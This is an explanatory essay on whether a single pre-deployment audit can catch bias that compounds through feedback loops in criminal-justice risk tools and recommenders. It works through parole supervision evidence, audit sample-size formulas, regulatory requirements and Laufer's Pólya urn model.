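# Can a single audit before deployment detect bias that compounds through feedback?

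## Audits, bias and feedback loops

Many institutions use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to, how closely to watch someone on parole, where to send the next police patrol, and what to put at the top of a news feed. A common safeguard is to audit the model by running it on known cases and checking how accurate it is and whether it treats different groups alike. But some models change the people and records they will later score, so a bias that is tiny during the audit might then grow. Can a single audit before launch catch such a bias?

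Parole, the supervised release of people from prison, shows how bias could compound through feedback. A parole officer looks at a risk score, which estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. According to *Community Supervision*, a Bureau of Justice Assistance guide for American agencies, the score frequently sets the intensity of supervision, meaning how often the parolee must report and whether in person, by phone or at a kiosk. Stricter supervision gives the officer more chances to notice a missed curfew or a failed drug test. These go on the record as technical violations, which are breaches of the conditions of release and need not be crimes. The longer record raises the score at the next assessment, which leads to even stricter supervision.

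There is decent evidence that closer supervision leads to more recorded violations. *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) reported a randomised trial at 14 American sites. In Houston, officers met parolees on the intensive programme about four times a month and the control group about twice. Within a year, 81 percent of the intensive group had a technical violation, against 33 percent of the controls. Arrests hardly differed, at 44 and 40 percent. Petersilia and Turner concluded that officially recorded recidivism measures the system's ability to detect offences and act on them. Illinois recently cut supervision from a year to six months for people leaving prison after lesser offences. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026) found that the share back in prison within a year fell by 9 to 10 percentage points, almost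 entirely because fewer people had their parole revoked for technical violations. New felony charges did not detectably change.

The scoring rules complete the feedback loop by counting past violations under supervision. *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2018) includes among the tool's scored items whether the person has committed violations while under supervision. In the *Indiana Risk Assessment System* (Judicial Conference of Indiana, 2010), the community supervision tool adds one point if a technical violation has ever sent the person from supervision to prison, and it requires a reassessment at least every twelve months. One point is a small share of the 49 available, but someone sent to prison can also lose a job and a stable address, which carry points of their own. Finding this loop in the rules does not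 show that its effect is strong.

Suppose two groups of parolees behave identically, but a new tool rates 42 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other as high-risk. The group gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of some decision or error, measured in percentage points. Here it is two points. A one-shot audit tests accuracy or fairness at a single point in time, on a fixed set of cases. For criminal risk tools, this typically means following a group of released defendants for a year or two and comparing rearrest rates across scores, as Laufer (2020) describes in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*. Such an audit might detect the two-point gap or miss it.

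In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data or people that it, or its successor, later handles. Each round consists of making decisions, observing the results, and updating the record or retraining the model. Once the tool is in use, the first group gets slightly more supervision, and so slightly more recorded violations. Bias compounds if these earlier decisions cause the gap to grow, for example from three points after one round to five after the next.

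### Open loops, closed loops and where the loop closes

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback loops using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that change over time. In an open-loop system, a person arrives, a model uses some facts about them to make a prediction, and a decision follows that has no effect on who or what arrives next. In a closed-loop system, the decision becomes an input to an earlier stage of the process.

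Retraining creates a feedback loop only if the model's decisions affect the data it is later trained on. If a lender updates its model every month with data that would have arrived whatever the model decided, the system is still open-loop. The difference matters for auditing because an audit usually tests only one component, the model. Engineers can work out how an open-loop system behaves by following its parts in order. For closed-loop systems, a tractable derivation is rarely available outside special cases, such as systems whose parts are all linear, so people turn to numerical methods, including simulation.

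Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the feedback loops into five types by the part of the process that the decision changes.

A sampling loop changes whose data a developer collects. Voice assistants have worked better for native speakers than for people with a foreign accent. If those with an accent stop using the product, the developer's new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next model may serve everyone else even worse. This can be hard to detect because people who have left no longer add to the error counts.

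An individual loop changes the person. For example, a news recommender that keeps promoting one side of a political issue may shift a reader's opinion, so that it is then recommending to someone with different tastes. In a feature loop, only the recorded description of the person changes. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, whether or not their underlying ability to repay has changed.

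In an outcome loop, the decision changes the very result that the model is trying to predict. A lender who considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The loop closes when that default is used again, for instance as training data. Finally, a model loop changes which cases the next model learns from. Lenders learn whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. Similarly, predictive policing systems record crime in the neighbourhoods that officers patrol.

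A single system can contain several of these loops at once, as the parole example does. If closer supervision merely uncovers more of the same behaviour, the loop runs through the features. If a curfew costs the parolee a job and makes unlawful behaviour more likely, as Laufer imagines, the loop runs through the individual. The loop can also run through the outcome. The developers of an older federal tool, the Risk Prediction Index, counted any revocation of supervision as recidivism, so a model trained on such data learns partly from officers' earlier decisions. All three loops look like a rising score from outside, but they need different repairs. Dropping technical violations from the score, for example, would weaken the feature loop but would not help the parolee who lost the job.

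Pagan and colleagues found that a feedback loop can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or even reduce it. Their evidence comes from simulations of a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups, so it shows that these outcomes are possible but not how often they occur.

In the simulated feature loop, two groups were equally interested in an item, but the system initially underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New information about users' interests was fed back into their profiles, and after 50,000 steps the error was roughly zero. The loop removed the bias because the new information was accurate. Houston's parole officers did not get such evidence, because what they found depended on how hard they had looked.

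The opposite happened in the simulated sampling loop. Users who received no recommendation left the platform, and each newcomer joined one of the groups with a probability equal to that group's current share. The second group started with 504 members and had 89 after 10,000 steps. An auditor who compared group sizes at the start would have found them almost equal. But the second group's average interest in the item was 0.3, against 0.7 in the first, and the system recommended it only where predicted interest exceeded 0.5. An auditor who compared recommendation rates at the start would have found a very large gap. An audit can therefore find nothing because there is very little to find, or because the auditor measured the wrong quantity.

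In a third simulation, of a model loop, the accuracy gap between two groups grew and then shrank. Predictions quickly became accurate for the first group but stayed poor for the second for a long time. Eventually they became accurate for both.

### What compounding is not

Several other processes produce a widening gap, or something that resembles one, and an argument about feedback should not get credit for them.

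A constant bias applied repeatedly can produce a growing cumulative gap without any feedback. Suppose a tool flags 10 percent of one group and 12 percent of another every year, and each year's result is independent of the last. After ten years, about 65 percent of the first group and 72 percent of the second have been flagged at least once. The cumulative gap has grown from two points to seven, but the yearly gap is still two points, whereas compounding would make the gap within each round grow. Anyone could have calculated the seven-point gap from the original audit result.

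Drift from outside causes is harder to distinguish from feedback. A financial crisis may reduce one group's incomes more than another's, so that default rates diverge and the lender's decisions diverge with them. Pagan and colleagues separate such shifts, which would have happened anyway, from shifts that the deployed model itself causes. The second kind is usually called performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcomes or the population it predicts. A trend over time isn't enough to tell the two apart. That requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system, which is why randomised trials like the one in Houston are so useful. Outside drift can make an old audit worthless even without feedback, and the remedy is then a new audit.

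Path dependence can also make identical starting cases end far apart because of chance early decisions. Laufer's simulated defendants all begin with a one-in-two chance of a high-risk label, but when each label weighs heavily on the next, their chances tend to end near one extreme or the other. If half of each group drifts to the top and half to the bottom, the gap between groups remains zero throughout. Any resulting injustice falls on individuals, so a test of group fairness would miss it even if repeated.

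### The argument

Laufer's paper is the starting point for the claim that one-shot audits are inadequate. It reports, from simulation, that even a very small or undetectable bias can grow over a series of risk-based decisions until the difference between groups is plain to see, and it concludes that current validation tests are not enough to approve criminal risk tools for use. Set out as steps, the reasoning is this:

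1. A bias can be too small for one audit to see.
2. The system's decisions feed back into the data or the people that it later judges.
3. The feedback enlarges the bias.
4. So passing a one-shot audit does not show that the system will stay fair.

Step 1 is a statistical question that depends on how many cases the auditor has. Step 2 is a factual claim about a particular system. It seems true for parole supervision, given the evidence from Houston and the scoring rules, but it is false for a model that never affects its own future inputs.

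Most of the dispute is over step 3. It fails as a general law, because some loops shrink the bias they start with. A loop enlarges a gap only if its loop gain, the factor by which one round multiplies the existing gap, is above one. The weaker claim that feedback *can* enlarge bias is much easier to defend. Step 4 needs only this weaker claim, because if bias could grow and the audit cannot rule that out, passing the audit does not show lasting fairness. But predicting that a particular tool will become unfair requires more, namely evidence that its loop has a gain above one in the agency that uses it.

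Step 1 may be the most dispensable. An audit might detect a two-point gap, and the agency might accept it as tolerable. If the gap then grows to twenty points, the audit has still misled everyone who relied on it, and a larger sample would not have prevented this.

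## What a single-point audit measures, and how small a bias it can see

Whether an audit can detect a small bias depends on what the auditor counts and how many people the auditor has data on. For criminal risk tools, the usual audit is a validation study, the follow-up of released defendants described earlier.

### A validation study, step by step

One of the largest such studies tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that estimates how defendants will behave if a judge releases them before trial. In *The Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues used Kentucky records supplied by the foundation that funded the tool. They started with 286,247 cases and dropped defendants under 18 and bookings from 2015 onwards, which left about 240,000. They then removed the 31.5 percent of cases in which the defendant had stayed in jail throughout, because someone in jail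 can't miss a court date, leaving 164,597 cases.

The PSA uses nine facts from administrative records and requires no interview, so researchers can score old cases much as a court officer would have. On the scale for new arrests, a pending charge adds three points, and an earlier sentence of more than two weeks in jail or prison adds two. The total, out of 13, becomes a score from 1 to 6.

DeMichele and colleagues then checked what happened before each case ended, which rarely takes more than nine months. Defendants missed a court date in 14.8 percent of cases, were arrested again in 10.6 percent, and were arrested for violence in 1.1 percent.

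The new-arrest rate rose with every step of the scale, from 3.9 percent at score 1 to 26.3 percent at score 6. Researchers summarize accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen case with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. The PSA's result was 65 percent, which is good by the conventions of the field.

Finally, the researchers compared groups. One test was calibration, which requires a given score to imply the same risk for every group. The PSA failed this test for missed court dates. At the lowest score, 11.4 percent of Black defendants missed court, compared with 6.7 percent of white defendants. At the highest score, the rates were 31.0 and 32.4 percent. Low scores therefore understated the risk for Black defendants. For new arrests, the error was smaller and in the opposite direction, with the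 odds of a new arrest 14 percent higher for white defendants at the same score.

Auditors can also compare error rates, such as the false positive rate, which is the share of people labeled high-risk among those who do not reoffend. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates, so passing a fairness audit means meeting the auditor's chosen measure of fairness. In a second audit of Kentucky's tool at the same point in time, *Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele and Baumgartner, 2021) used the same 164,597 cases to compare five error measures between Black and white defendants.

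The other two validation studies that Laufer reviews are far smaller. Both tested the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a 54-item interview about criminal history, work, family, drug use and other topics. Lowenkamp, Lovins and Latessa (2009), in *Validating the Level of Service Inventory-Revised and the Level of Service Inventory*, tested it on 483 people on probation, followed for 18 months according to Laufer, and found that it predicted reoffending, with similar results for men and women. Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues (2008), in *The LSI-R and the Compas*, followed 975 men for 12 months after their release from New Jersey prisons. They found that both the LSI-R and COMPAS, a commercial rival, had "inconsistent validity" across ethnic and racial groups.

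One-shot audits do find bias. Two of Laufer's three examples reported a racial difference, but he objects to what they leave out. A validation study typically counts rearrests and little else. If a high score leads to someone losing a job or breaks up a household, the study does not record this as an outcome, although the next assessment may well count it as a risk factor. A longer draft, *Beyond Validity* (Laufer, 2021), cites a 2004 warning from the US National Research Council that measuring discrimination at one place and time may reveal very little about how it accumulates.

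The Kentucky study nearly had the data needed to study feedback. It counts cases rather than people, so a defendant whom police arrested three times in 18 months can appear three times. Those repeat appearances are rounds of the feedback loop, but the analysis treats every case as separate. The sample also starts in July 2013, the month Kentucky began using the PSA, so the audit measured a tool already in use, and judges could see its scores when they decided whom to release.

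### Why practitioners run these studies

Practitioners begin their case for scoring tools by comparing them with what they replaced. Lowenkamp and Bechtel's *The Predictive Validity of the LSI-R on a Sample of Offenders* recounts that officers used to judge risk from a file or an interview and their own "gut feelings", which other people could not easily check or repeat. A scoring tool can be checked, but one that worked where its developers built it may fail elsewhere. Lowenkamp and Bechtel therefore tested the LSI-R on 1,145 people on probation and parole in Iowa, and found it about as accurate as the PSA was in Kentucky.

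Local results also help an agency decide where "high-risk" should begin, which matters because several studies have found that putting low-risk people into intensive programmes makes them more likely to reoffend. Validation can also expose bad practice by staff. In one study that Lowenkamp and Bechtel cite, LSI-R scores predicted reoffending when trained staff did the scoring (a correlation of 0.21) but not detectably when untrained staff did (0.08).

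APPR's *PSA Research*, a summary from a project that supports courts in using the PSA, argues that courts can have some confidence that the tool, combined with professional judgment, will improve their decisions, because validations in several states have given broadly consistent results.

A validation study can show that a tool ranks people better than chance in a particular place, and an agency that skipped it would be reckless. Practitioners generally don't treat one validation as permanent. Lowenkamp and colleagues advise agencies to keep validating the LSI-R "on a regular basis", so that they can adjust the cutoffs as the population changes and check that staff still score people properly. These reasons cover drift from outside causes and sloppy scoring, but not the possibility that the tool itself changes the population.

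### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a tool labels one group high-risk more often than another. Even if the tool treats both groups identically, the two samples will differ a little by chance. Auditors usually call a difference significant if a fair tool would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a test of a given size detects a difference that really exists, and a common target is 80 percent. With those two settings, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

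n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true rates and d is the gap between them. The 7.85 comes from the settings: it is the square of 1.96 (for the 5 percent) plus 0.84 (for the 80 percent). If the tool labels about half of each group high-risk, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, and the formula reduces to n = 3.92/d². Detecting a one-point gap then takes 3.92/0.0001, or about 39,200 people per group. Because d is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of people.

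The formula can also give the smallest gap that a given sample can reliably reveal. The table lists this gap for the studies above and two more. RTI's *Pierce County WA Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the PSA* (2023), from a research institute that has validated the tool in several counties, is typical of local studies, with 4,111 released people. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prisons. All the figures assume that the tool labels half of each group high-risk. Those marked "even split" also assume two groups of equal size, which understates the smallest detectable gap because real groups are seldom equal.

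| Study | Groups compared | Smallest gap an audit finds four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 483 people, even split | 12.7 points |
| Lowenkamp and Bechtel | 970 white, 175 non-white | 11.5 points |
| Fass and colleagues | 975 men, even split | 9.0 points |
| National Institute of Justice, women | about 2,100 white, 1,200 Black | 5.0 points |
| RTI | 4,111 people, even split | 4.4 points |
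| National Institute of Justice, men | about 10,900 white, 14,800 Black | 1.8 points |
| DeMichele and colleagues | 133,517 white, 27,656 Black cases | 0.9 points |

The parole example in the previous section had a gap of two percentage points, 42 percent against 40. An auditor would need about 9,500 people per group to detect it reliably. With 975 people in all, the chance of detecting it is about 10 percent, compared with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the tool is perfectly fair, so the audit is almost useless for finding a gap this small. Even if the audit measured no gap, the real one could easily be six points in either direction. Reporting that range would mislead fewer people than reporting "no significant difference".

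So the first step of Laufer's argument holds at the sample sizes usual in this field, though "undetectable" should be quantified. Pierce County's sample of 4,111 people came from two years of bookings. At that rate, with two equal groups, the county would need about 38 years to collect enough people to detect a one-point gap. Kentucky could do it in 18 months by pooling data from the whole state.

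Large lenders and online platforms usually have enough records to detect a small bias. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests a method for correcting unfair decisions on data from several fields. One dataset held 1,348,099 completed loans. If those were split evenly between two groups, an auditor could reliably detect a gap as small as a quarter of a percentage point. Another dataset held only 395 mathematics students, and with the same even split the smallest gap an auditor could reliably detect would be 14 points.

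An audit's resolution is worse than the table suggests, partly because it depends largely on the size of the smaller group. Lowenkamp and Bechtel's Iowa sample included only 53 non-white parolees. For them, the correlation between LSI-R score and rearrest was 0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.36. For white parolees it was 0.28, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.40. It is unclear from these results whether the LSI-R was useless for non-white parolees or about as good as it was for white parolees.

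Comparing false positive rates requires an even larger sample, because only people who were not rearrested count. If half of the 975 New Jersey men had been rearrested, the comparison would include about 244 men per group and could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more.

A gap of a given number of percentage points is easier to detect when the decision is rarer. If a tool labels only a tenth of people high-risk, 975 people are enough to detect a gap of five or six percentage points. But with a gap that size, one group gets the label at least about 1.5 times as often as the other.

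Even with a huge sample, an auditor must choose a threshold for statistical significance. In Kentucky, police made new arrests in 11.1 percent of Black defendants' cases and 10.7 percent of white defendants' cases. That difference is small but significant at the usual 5 percent level. DeMichele and colleagues used a much stricter level of 0.1 percent because the sample was large, and so reported no significant difference. They applied the same level to the PSA's accuracy in predicting violent arrests, which was 63 percent for Black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants, and called the difference large but not significant. APPR then tells courts in its summary that the PSA predicts new arrests and violent arrests equally well for both groups.

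A strict standard is reasonable for someone who doesn't want to raise the alarm over trifles. For someone who suspects that trifles grow, it is the wrong choice, because it buys fewer false alarms at the price of missing more small gaps. (There is a complication. Since one person can appear several times in the Kentucky data, 164,597 cases carry less information than 164,597 people would, and the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the standard formulas imply.)

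Comparing how often the tool labels each group high-risk is easier because it needs no follow-up. The auditor can score every old case, including those of people who never left jail. The PSA's developers analysed about 750,000 cases from across the United States. A one-point gap is easy to detect in a sample that large, and most agencies that miss it either haven't looked or have looked only at their own county.

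A larger sample reduces random error but cannot correct a biased outcome measure. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a tool can predict arrests perfectly and still overstate that group's offending. DeMichele and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether longer criminal records reflect more crime or more enforcement. The Justice Department has considered training its federal prison tool on reconvictions instead of rearrests, which might remove part of the problem, but in its 2024 report it could not yet say when the data would be available.

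### What the rules require over time

Good figures on how often organisations repeat their audits are hard to find. Narla states that they typically audit once, at launch, and rarely monitor afterwards, but gives no count. Two widely used free toolkits for measuring fairness, AIF360 and Fairlearn, suit that habit because each produces a report for a single moment. For the PSA, a criminal risk tool, APPR lists mostly one local validation study per place. One exception is Lucas County, Ohio, where researchers revalidated the tool but could not reproduce earlier results, including those in a 2016 report.

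Some laws now require repeated audits. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must divide each sex and race category's selection rate by the highest category's rate. The data should come from real use of the tool, but the auditor may use test data if there isn't enough. Each audit still measures bias at only one point. Comparing the yearly results could reveal a widening gap, but the law does not require anyone to compare them, to explain the cause, or to stop using a tool whose ratios are poor.

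Two audits may not be enough either. Both have random error, so the smallest change they can reliably detect is about 1.4 times the smallest gap that one audit can. With 975 people each year, the gap would have to widen by about 13 points to be reliably detected.

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Justice Department to revalidate PATTERN, the tool that scores people in federal prisons, every year. People in the two lower risk bands can earn an extra five days' credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes. The National Institute of Justice's fourth revalidation report again found that PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The earliest versions had the same bias. The department has since moved the boundaries between risk bands, which reduced the racial impact, but the difference in prediction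 persists.

So far, these annual audits could not have detected feedback, although they look like the repeated audit that Laufer's critique calls for. Everyone in the four reports had left prison by the end of September 2019, before the prison service began assessing everyone in its custody with a version of PATTERN published in January 2020. Researchers calculated the scores in the reports afterwards from older records, which PATTERN could not yet have affected. Because the audits use a three-year follow-up, even annual audits can be years behind the system they check.

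The US Food and Drug Administration ties repeat testing to changes in the software. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI can describe in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test each new version, and what risks the changes carry, including unintended bias. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The guidance also recommends considering the cumulative effect of all the planned changes, which comes closer to the problem of compounding than New York's law does. But it covers only the effects of changing the device. A device that never changes could still alter how doctors treat patients and record their care, and the plan would not prompt anyone to check for this.

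The European Union's AI Act (2024) is the only one of these texts that mentions feedback loops. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures. This requires developers to analyse the loop, which a snapshot audit does not, but the article does not specify a method.

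Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after deployment. A parole tool with fixed points, such as Indiana's, does not continue to learn, and its loop runs through the parolee's record. Article 15(4) would probably not apply to that loop if a European agency used such a tool. Article 10, which covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, applies more broadly. It requires providers to examine those data for likely biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

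Two other provisions of the Act apply after the first assessment. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified at the first one. The American device guidance takes a similar approach. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including the one on feedback loops. In principle this is the strongest duty, because providers must measure repeatedly and check what the loop is doing. But they need not collect sensitive operational data from police forces that use their systems, and in predictive policing those may be the data that would reveal the loop.

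These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

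## Whether a small bias grows over repeated decisions

A bias that an audit misses because it is small may stay small. Laufer's argument depends on the bias growing, and the basis for expecting this is a mathematical model of repeated risk assessments. Before this model, social scientists studying schools and workplaces had already asked whether many slight injustices add up to a large one.

### Earlier work on accumulating bias

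Laufer takes the warning about one-off measurements from a chapter on cumulative disadvantage in the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004). If researchers study hiring, evaluation, promotion and pay separately and find a small effect of discrimination in each, they might conclude that discrimination hardly matters, even though the four effects together could produce a large difference between two careers.

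The council also described how discrimination can compound instead of only adding up, because one act of discrimination makes another more likely. For example, a teacher who expects little of a Black pupil may cause that pupil to do worse. The poor marks then seem to justify the expectation, the next teacher expects even less, and the gap widens further.

The council called the chapter "necessarily quite speculative" because very few researchers had tried to estimate cumulative effects. One study it cites found only a small difference in pay between Black and white graduates when employers first hired them, and a larger one in later years. Accumulating discrimination would produce that pattern, but other causes might too. The council also cites gaps that closed. For example, descendants of enslaved Americans caught up in literacy with descendants of free Black Americans within two generations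 of the Civil War, so even an enormous initial disadvantage does not always grow.

For workplaces, the council relied on *Male-Female Differences* (1996), a two-page paper by Martell, Lane and Emrich. They ran a computer simulation of promotions in a company where men received slightly higher performance ratings than women, and found far fewer women than men at the top. A hand calculation shows the same effect. Suppose a company has seven levels of management, women hold half the jobs at the bottom, and a woman is nine-tenths as likely as a man to win each promotion. After six promotions there are 53 women for every 100 men, so women hold 35 percent of the jobs at the top.

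In a follow-up study, *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) compared several explanations for why so few women were in senior management. Their largest simulated company had 27,531 managers on seven levels. Their smallest had 757 on five levels, and it had more women near the top because fewer contests separated the top from the bottom. Of the explanations they tested, a bonus for men in performance evaluations had the strongest effect. But even the larger of the two bonuses, 5 percent, left women with more than the 17 percent of senior posts that the simulation was meant to reproduce. When they added a split between operating and support careers, women's share of chief executives in the largest company fell to 5 percent.

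The original result also depends on its assumptions. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, rebuilt the 1996 simulation and found that the male advantage takes decades of ordinary promotion cycles to develop. It also requires that the average difference between men's and women's ratings stay constant, that ratings vary equally within each sex, and that managers leave at random and at a low, steady rate. The effect weakened when more people left or when departures depended more on performance. A difference between the sexes in the spread of ratings often mattered more than a difference in the average.

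These simulations support the claim that a small bias can have large results if an organisation applies it often enough, but they provide little evidence about feedback. In the 1996 version, men's advantage in the ratings is the same in every cycle, regardless of the previous cycle's results, so an accurate audit of one level would have been enough to predict the composition of the top level.

### Risk assessment as an urn

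In *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, Laufer (2019) built a model in which each assessment affects the next. The 2020 paper and the longer draft both reuse the model.

In the model, a person goes through a series of assessments, each ending in a label of high or low risk. Let p be the chance that the next label is "high". After each label, p becomes a weighted average of its old value and the label, which counts as 1 if high and 0 if low. A high-risk label therefore raises the chance of another, and a low-risk label lowers it. Early labels carry more weight than later ones, because Laufer expects one more label to matter less when someone already has a long record.

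This is a Pólya urn, a random process that the mathematician George Pólya devised to model infectious disease. An urn contains some blue balls, which stand for high risk, and some red balls, which stand for low risk. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it along with k extra balls of the same colour. If the urn holds n balls and a share p of them are blue, it has pn blue balls. After a blue draw it has pn + k blue balls out of n + k, and after a red draw it has pn out of n + k. With X standing for the label, 1 or 0, both cases fit in one line:

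p(new) = (pn + kX) / (n + k) = p × n/(n + k) + X × k/(n + k)

The two fractions are the weights on the old chance and the new label. In the simplest version, the urn starts with one ball of each colour and k is 1. A person's chance then starts at one half and rises to two-thirds after one high-risk label and three-quarters after two. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, another label moves the chance by less than one percentage point, so each person's chance settles.

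In the simplest version, the person's chance of a high-risk label is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1 in the long run, because every possible number of high-risk labels is equally likely. The probability of the labels high, high, low is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. For high, low, high it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, because the order of the labels doesn't affect the probability. A particular sequence of n labels with h high ones has probability h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!, where h! means h × (h − 1) × … × 1. There are n!/(h!(n − h)!) such sequences, so the probability of getting h high labels in any order is 1/(n + 1), whatever h is. Someone with ten labels is therefore equally likely to have had none, five or ten high-risk ones.

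The same steps work for other urns. If an urn starts with B₀ blue and R₀ red balls, the long-run chance follows a beta distribution with parameters B₀/k and R₀/k. Laufer takes this theorem from a survey by Robin Pemantle. The distribution is hump-shaped when both parameters are above 1 and U-shaped when both are below 1, so a large k pushes people towards the extremes.

The model simplifies a good deal. It ignores the order of events, which some real tools take into account. Laufer notes, for example, that the PSA gives weight to whether a missed court date fell within the past two years. Laufer also uses p for both the probability that someone will offend and the probability that the tool will label them high-risk, although the two can differ. The urn follows the same path whether the loop has changed the parolee's behaviour or only lengthened the record, but the higher score will prove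 accurate in a later validation study in the first case and too high in the second.

### Identical people and the weight of a label

Laufer first uses the urn to model defendants who start out identical, each with a 50 percent chance of a high-risk label. The urn begins with one ball of each colour, and k sets how much each label matters. Laufer simulates 30 defendants over 15 assessments, once with k at 0.1 and once with k at 10. The table gives the exact long-run results for these two settings and for the simplest urn. The standard deviation measures how widely people's final chances spread around the average. With equal starting numbers it is 1/(2√(2a + 1)), where a is B₀/k, and it cannot exceed 50 percentage points.

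| k | Chance of a high-risk label after one such label | Standard deviation of long-run chances | People who end below 10 percent or above 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 percent | 11 points | almost none |
| 1 | 67 percent | 29 points | 20 percent |
| 10 | 92 percent | 46 points | 81 percent |

When k is 0.1, more than nine in ten defendants end up with a 30 to 70 percent chance of getting a given label. When k is 10, most end up almost certain to get the same label every time. The defendants are identical at the start, and they diverge only because of chance in their first few labels.

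Path dependence this extreme requires a very strong feedback loop. When k is 10, the first label adds ten balls to an urn that held two, so it counts five times as much as everything previously known about the person. Laufer chose both values for illustration and did not estimate them from the Philadelphia sentencing records that the thesis also analyses. Path dependence also does not, by itself, create a gap between two groups that start out equal.

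### Why the average does not move

Suppose the two groups do start slightly apart. Someone with a chance p of a high-risk label moves up to (pn + k)/(n + k) with probability p, and down to pn/(n + k) with probability 1 − p. The average of the two outcomes is

[p(pn + k) + (1 − p)pn] / (n + k) = (pn + pk) / (n + k) = p

So the average chance after the next label is exactly what it was before, whatever the value of k, which means this urn has a loop gain of exactly one. In the earlier parole example, one group starts at 42 percent and the other at 40. With the strong loop, where k is 10, one assessment raises the chance to 90 percent for 42 percent of the first group and lowers it to 7 percent for the other 58 percent. The first group's average is still 42 percent and the second's is still 40, and both would be the same after a thousand assessments.

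Laufer derives this result in the thesis and repeats it in the longer draft, concluding that unequal starting points alone are unlikely to make the treatment of Black and white defendants grow further apart, although they do keep it unequal. In the recommender that Pagan and colleagues simulated, accurate new information removed the initial error, but the urn model has no mechanism for correcting one.

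This kind of persistence can arise even when no decision is biased against a group. *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent* (Siniscalchi and Veronesi, 2026) models a profession in which established researchers judge newcomers, who become the next generation of judges. The rules are neutral between two equally productive groups, but the groups differ mildly in other ways and the judges favour people who resemble themselves, so the initially dominant group stays dominant.

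In the urn, a strong loop does change how the gap is spread across people. At the start, everyone in the first parole group has a slightly higher chance of a high-risk label than people in the other group. At the end, with k at 10, roughly two more people in every hundred are nearly certain to get one than in the other group. Those few people now bear the whole gap, but an auditor who compares group averages would measure two points both times.

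This result fits poorly with the central claim of the 2020 paper. Laufer presents the growth of a tiny bias there as a finding from simulation, but the paper contains no simulation of group bias, since none of its simulated defendants belongs to a group. The simulation that could support the claim is in the 2019 thesis and in the longer draft, which is still on Laufer's website, marked "unpublished".

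### One extra point at every decision

To get growth, Laufer adds a new bias at every assessment. The update becomes

p(new) = γp + ρR + (1 − γ − ρ)X

Here γ is the weight on the old chance, R is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones, and ρ is the size of the bias. No tool in use takes race as an input, so Laufer assumes that race enters through facts that correlate with it and rarely change, such as education, age at first arrest and family criminal history. The simulation sets ρ at 0.01 and follows 15 defendants through 100 assessments.

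The average result needs no simulation. The label X equals 1 with probability p, so on average it can be replaced by p, and γ then cancels out. The average for white defendants becomes 0.99 times what it was. The average for Black defendants becomes 0.99 times what it was, plus one point. The gap between them therefore follows a simple rule:

gap(new) = 0.99 × gap(old) + 1 point

If both groups start at 50 percent, the gap after n updates is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1 point after one update, 9.6 points after ten and 63 points after a hundred. By then, the average has risen to 82 percent for Black defendants and fallen to 18 percent for white defendants.

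This is the strongest argument that a launch audit can miss a bias that later becomes severe. An audit as large as the New Jersey study, with 975 people, would usually not detect the bias until about the tenth update. If an agency reassesses people once a year, the longest interval Indiana allows, the tenth update comes after ten years. The 63-point gap would take a century to develop, and Laufer agrees that a hundred identical, evenly spaced assessments of one person are unrealistic.

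But the example is poor evidence about feedback from decisions, because γ, the weight on the labels, cancels out of the average gap. If γ were zero, so that no label ever affected anyone's future, the gap would grow just as fast. It grows because the model carries each person's risk forward and adds another point to it at every assessment. The 0.99 in the rule, which acts on the existing gap, shrinks it slightly.

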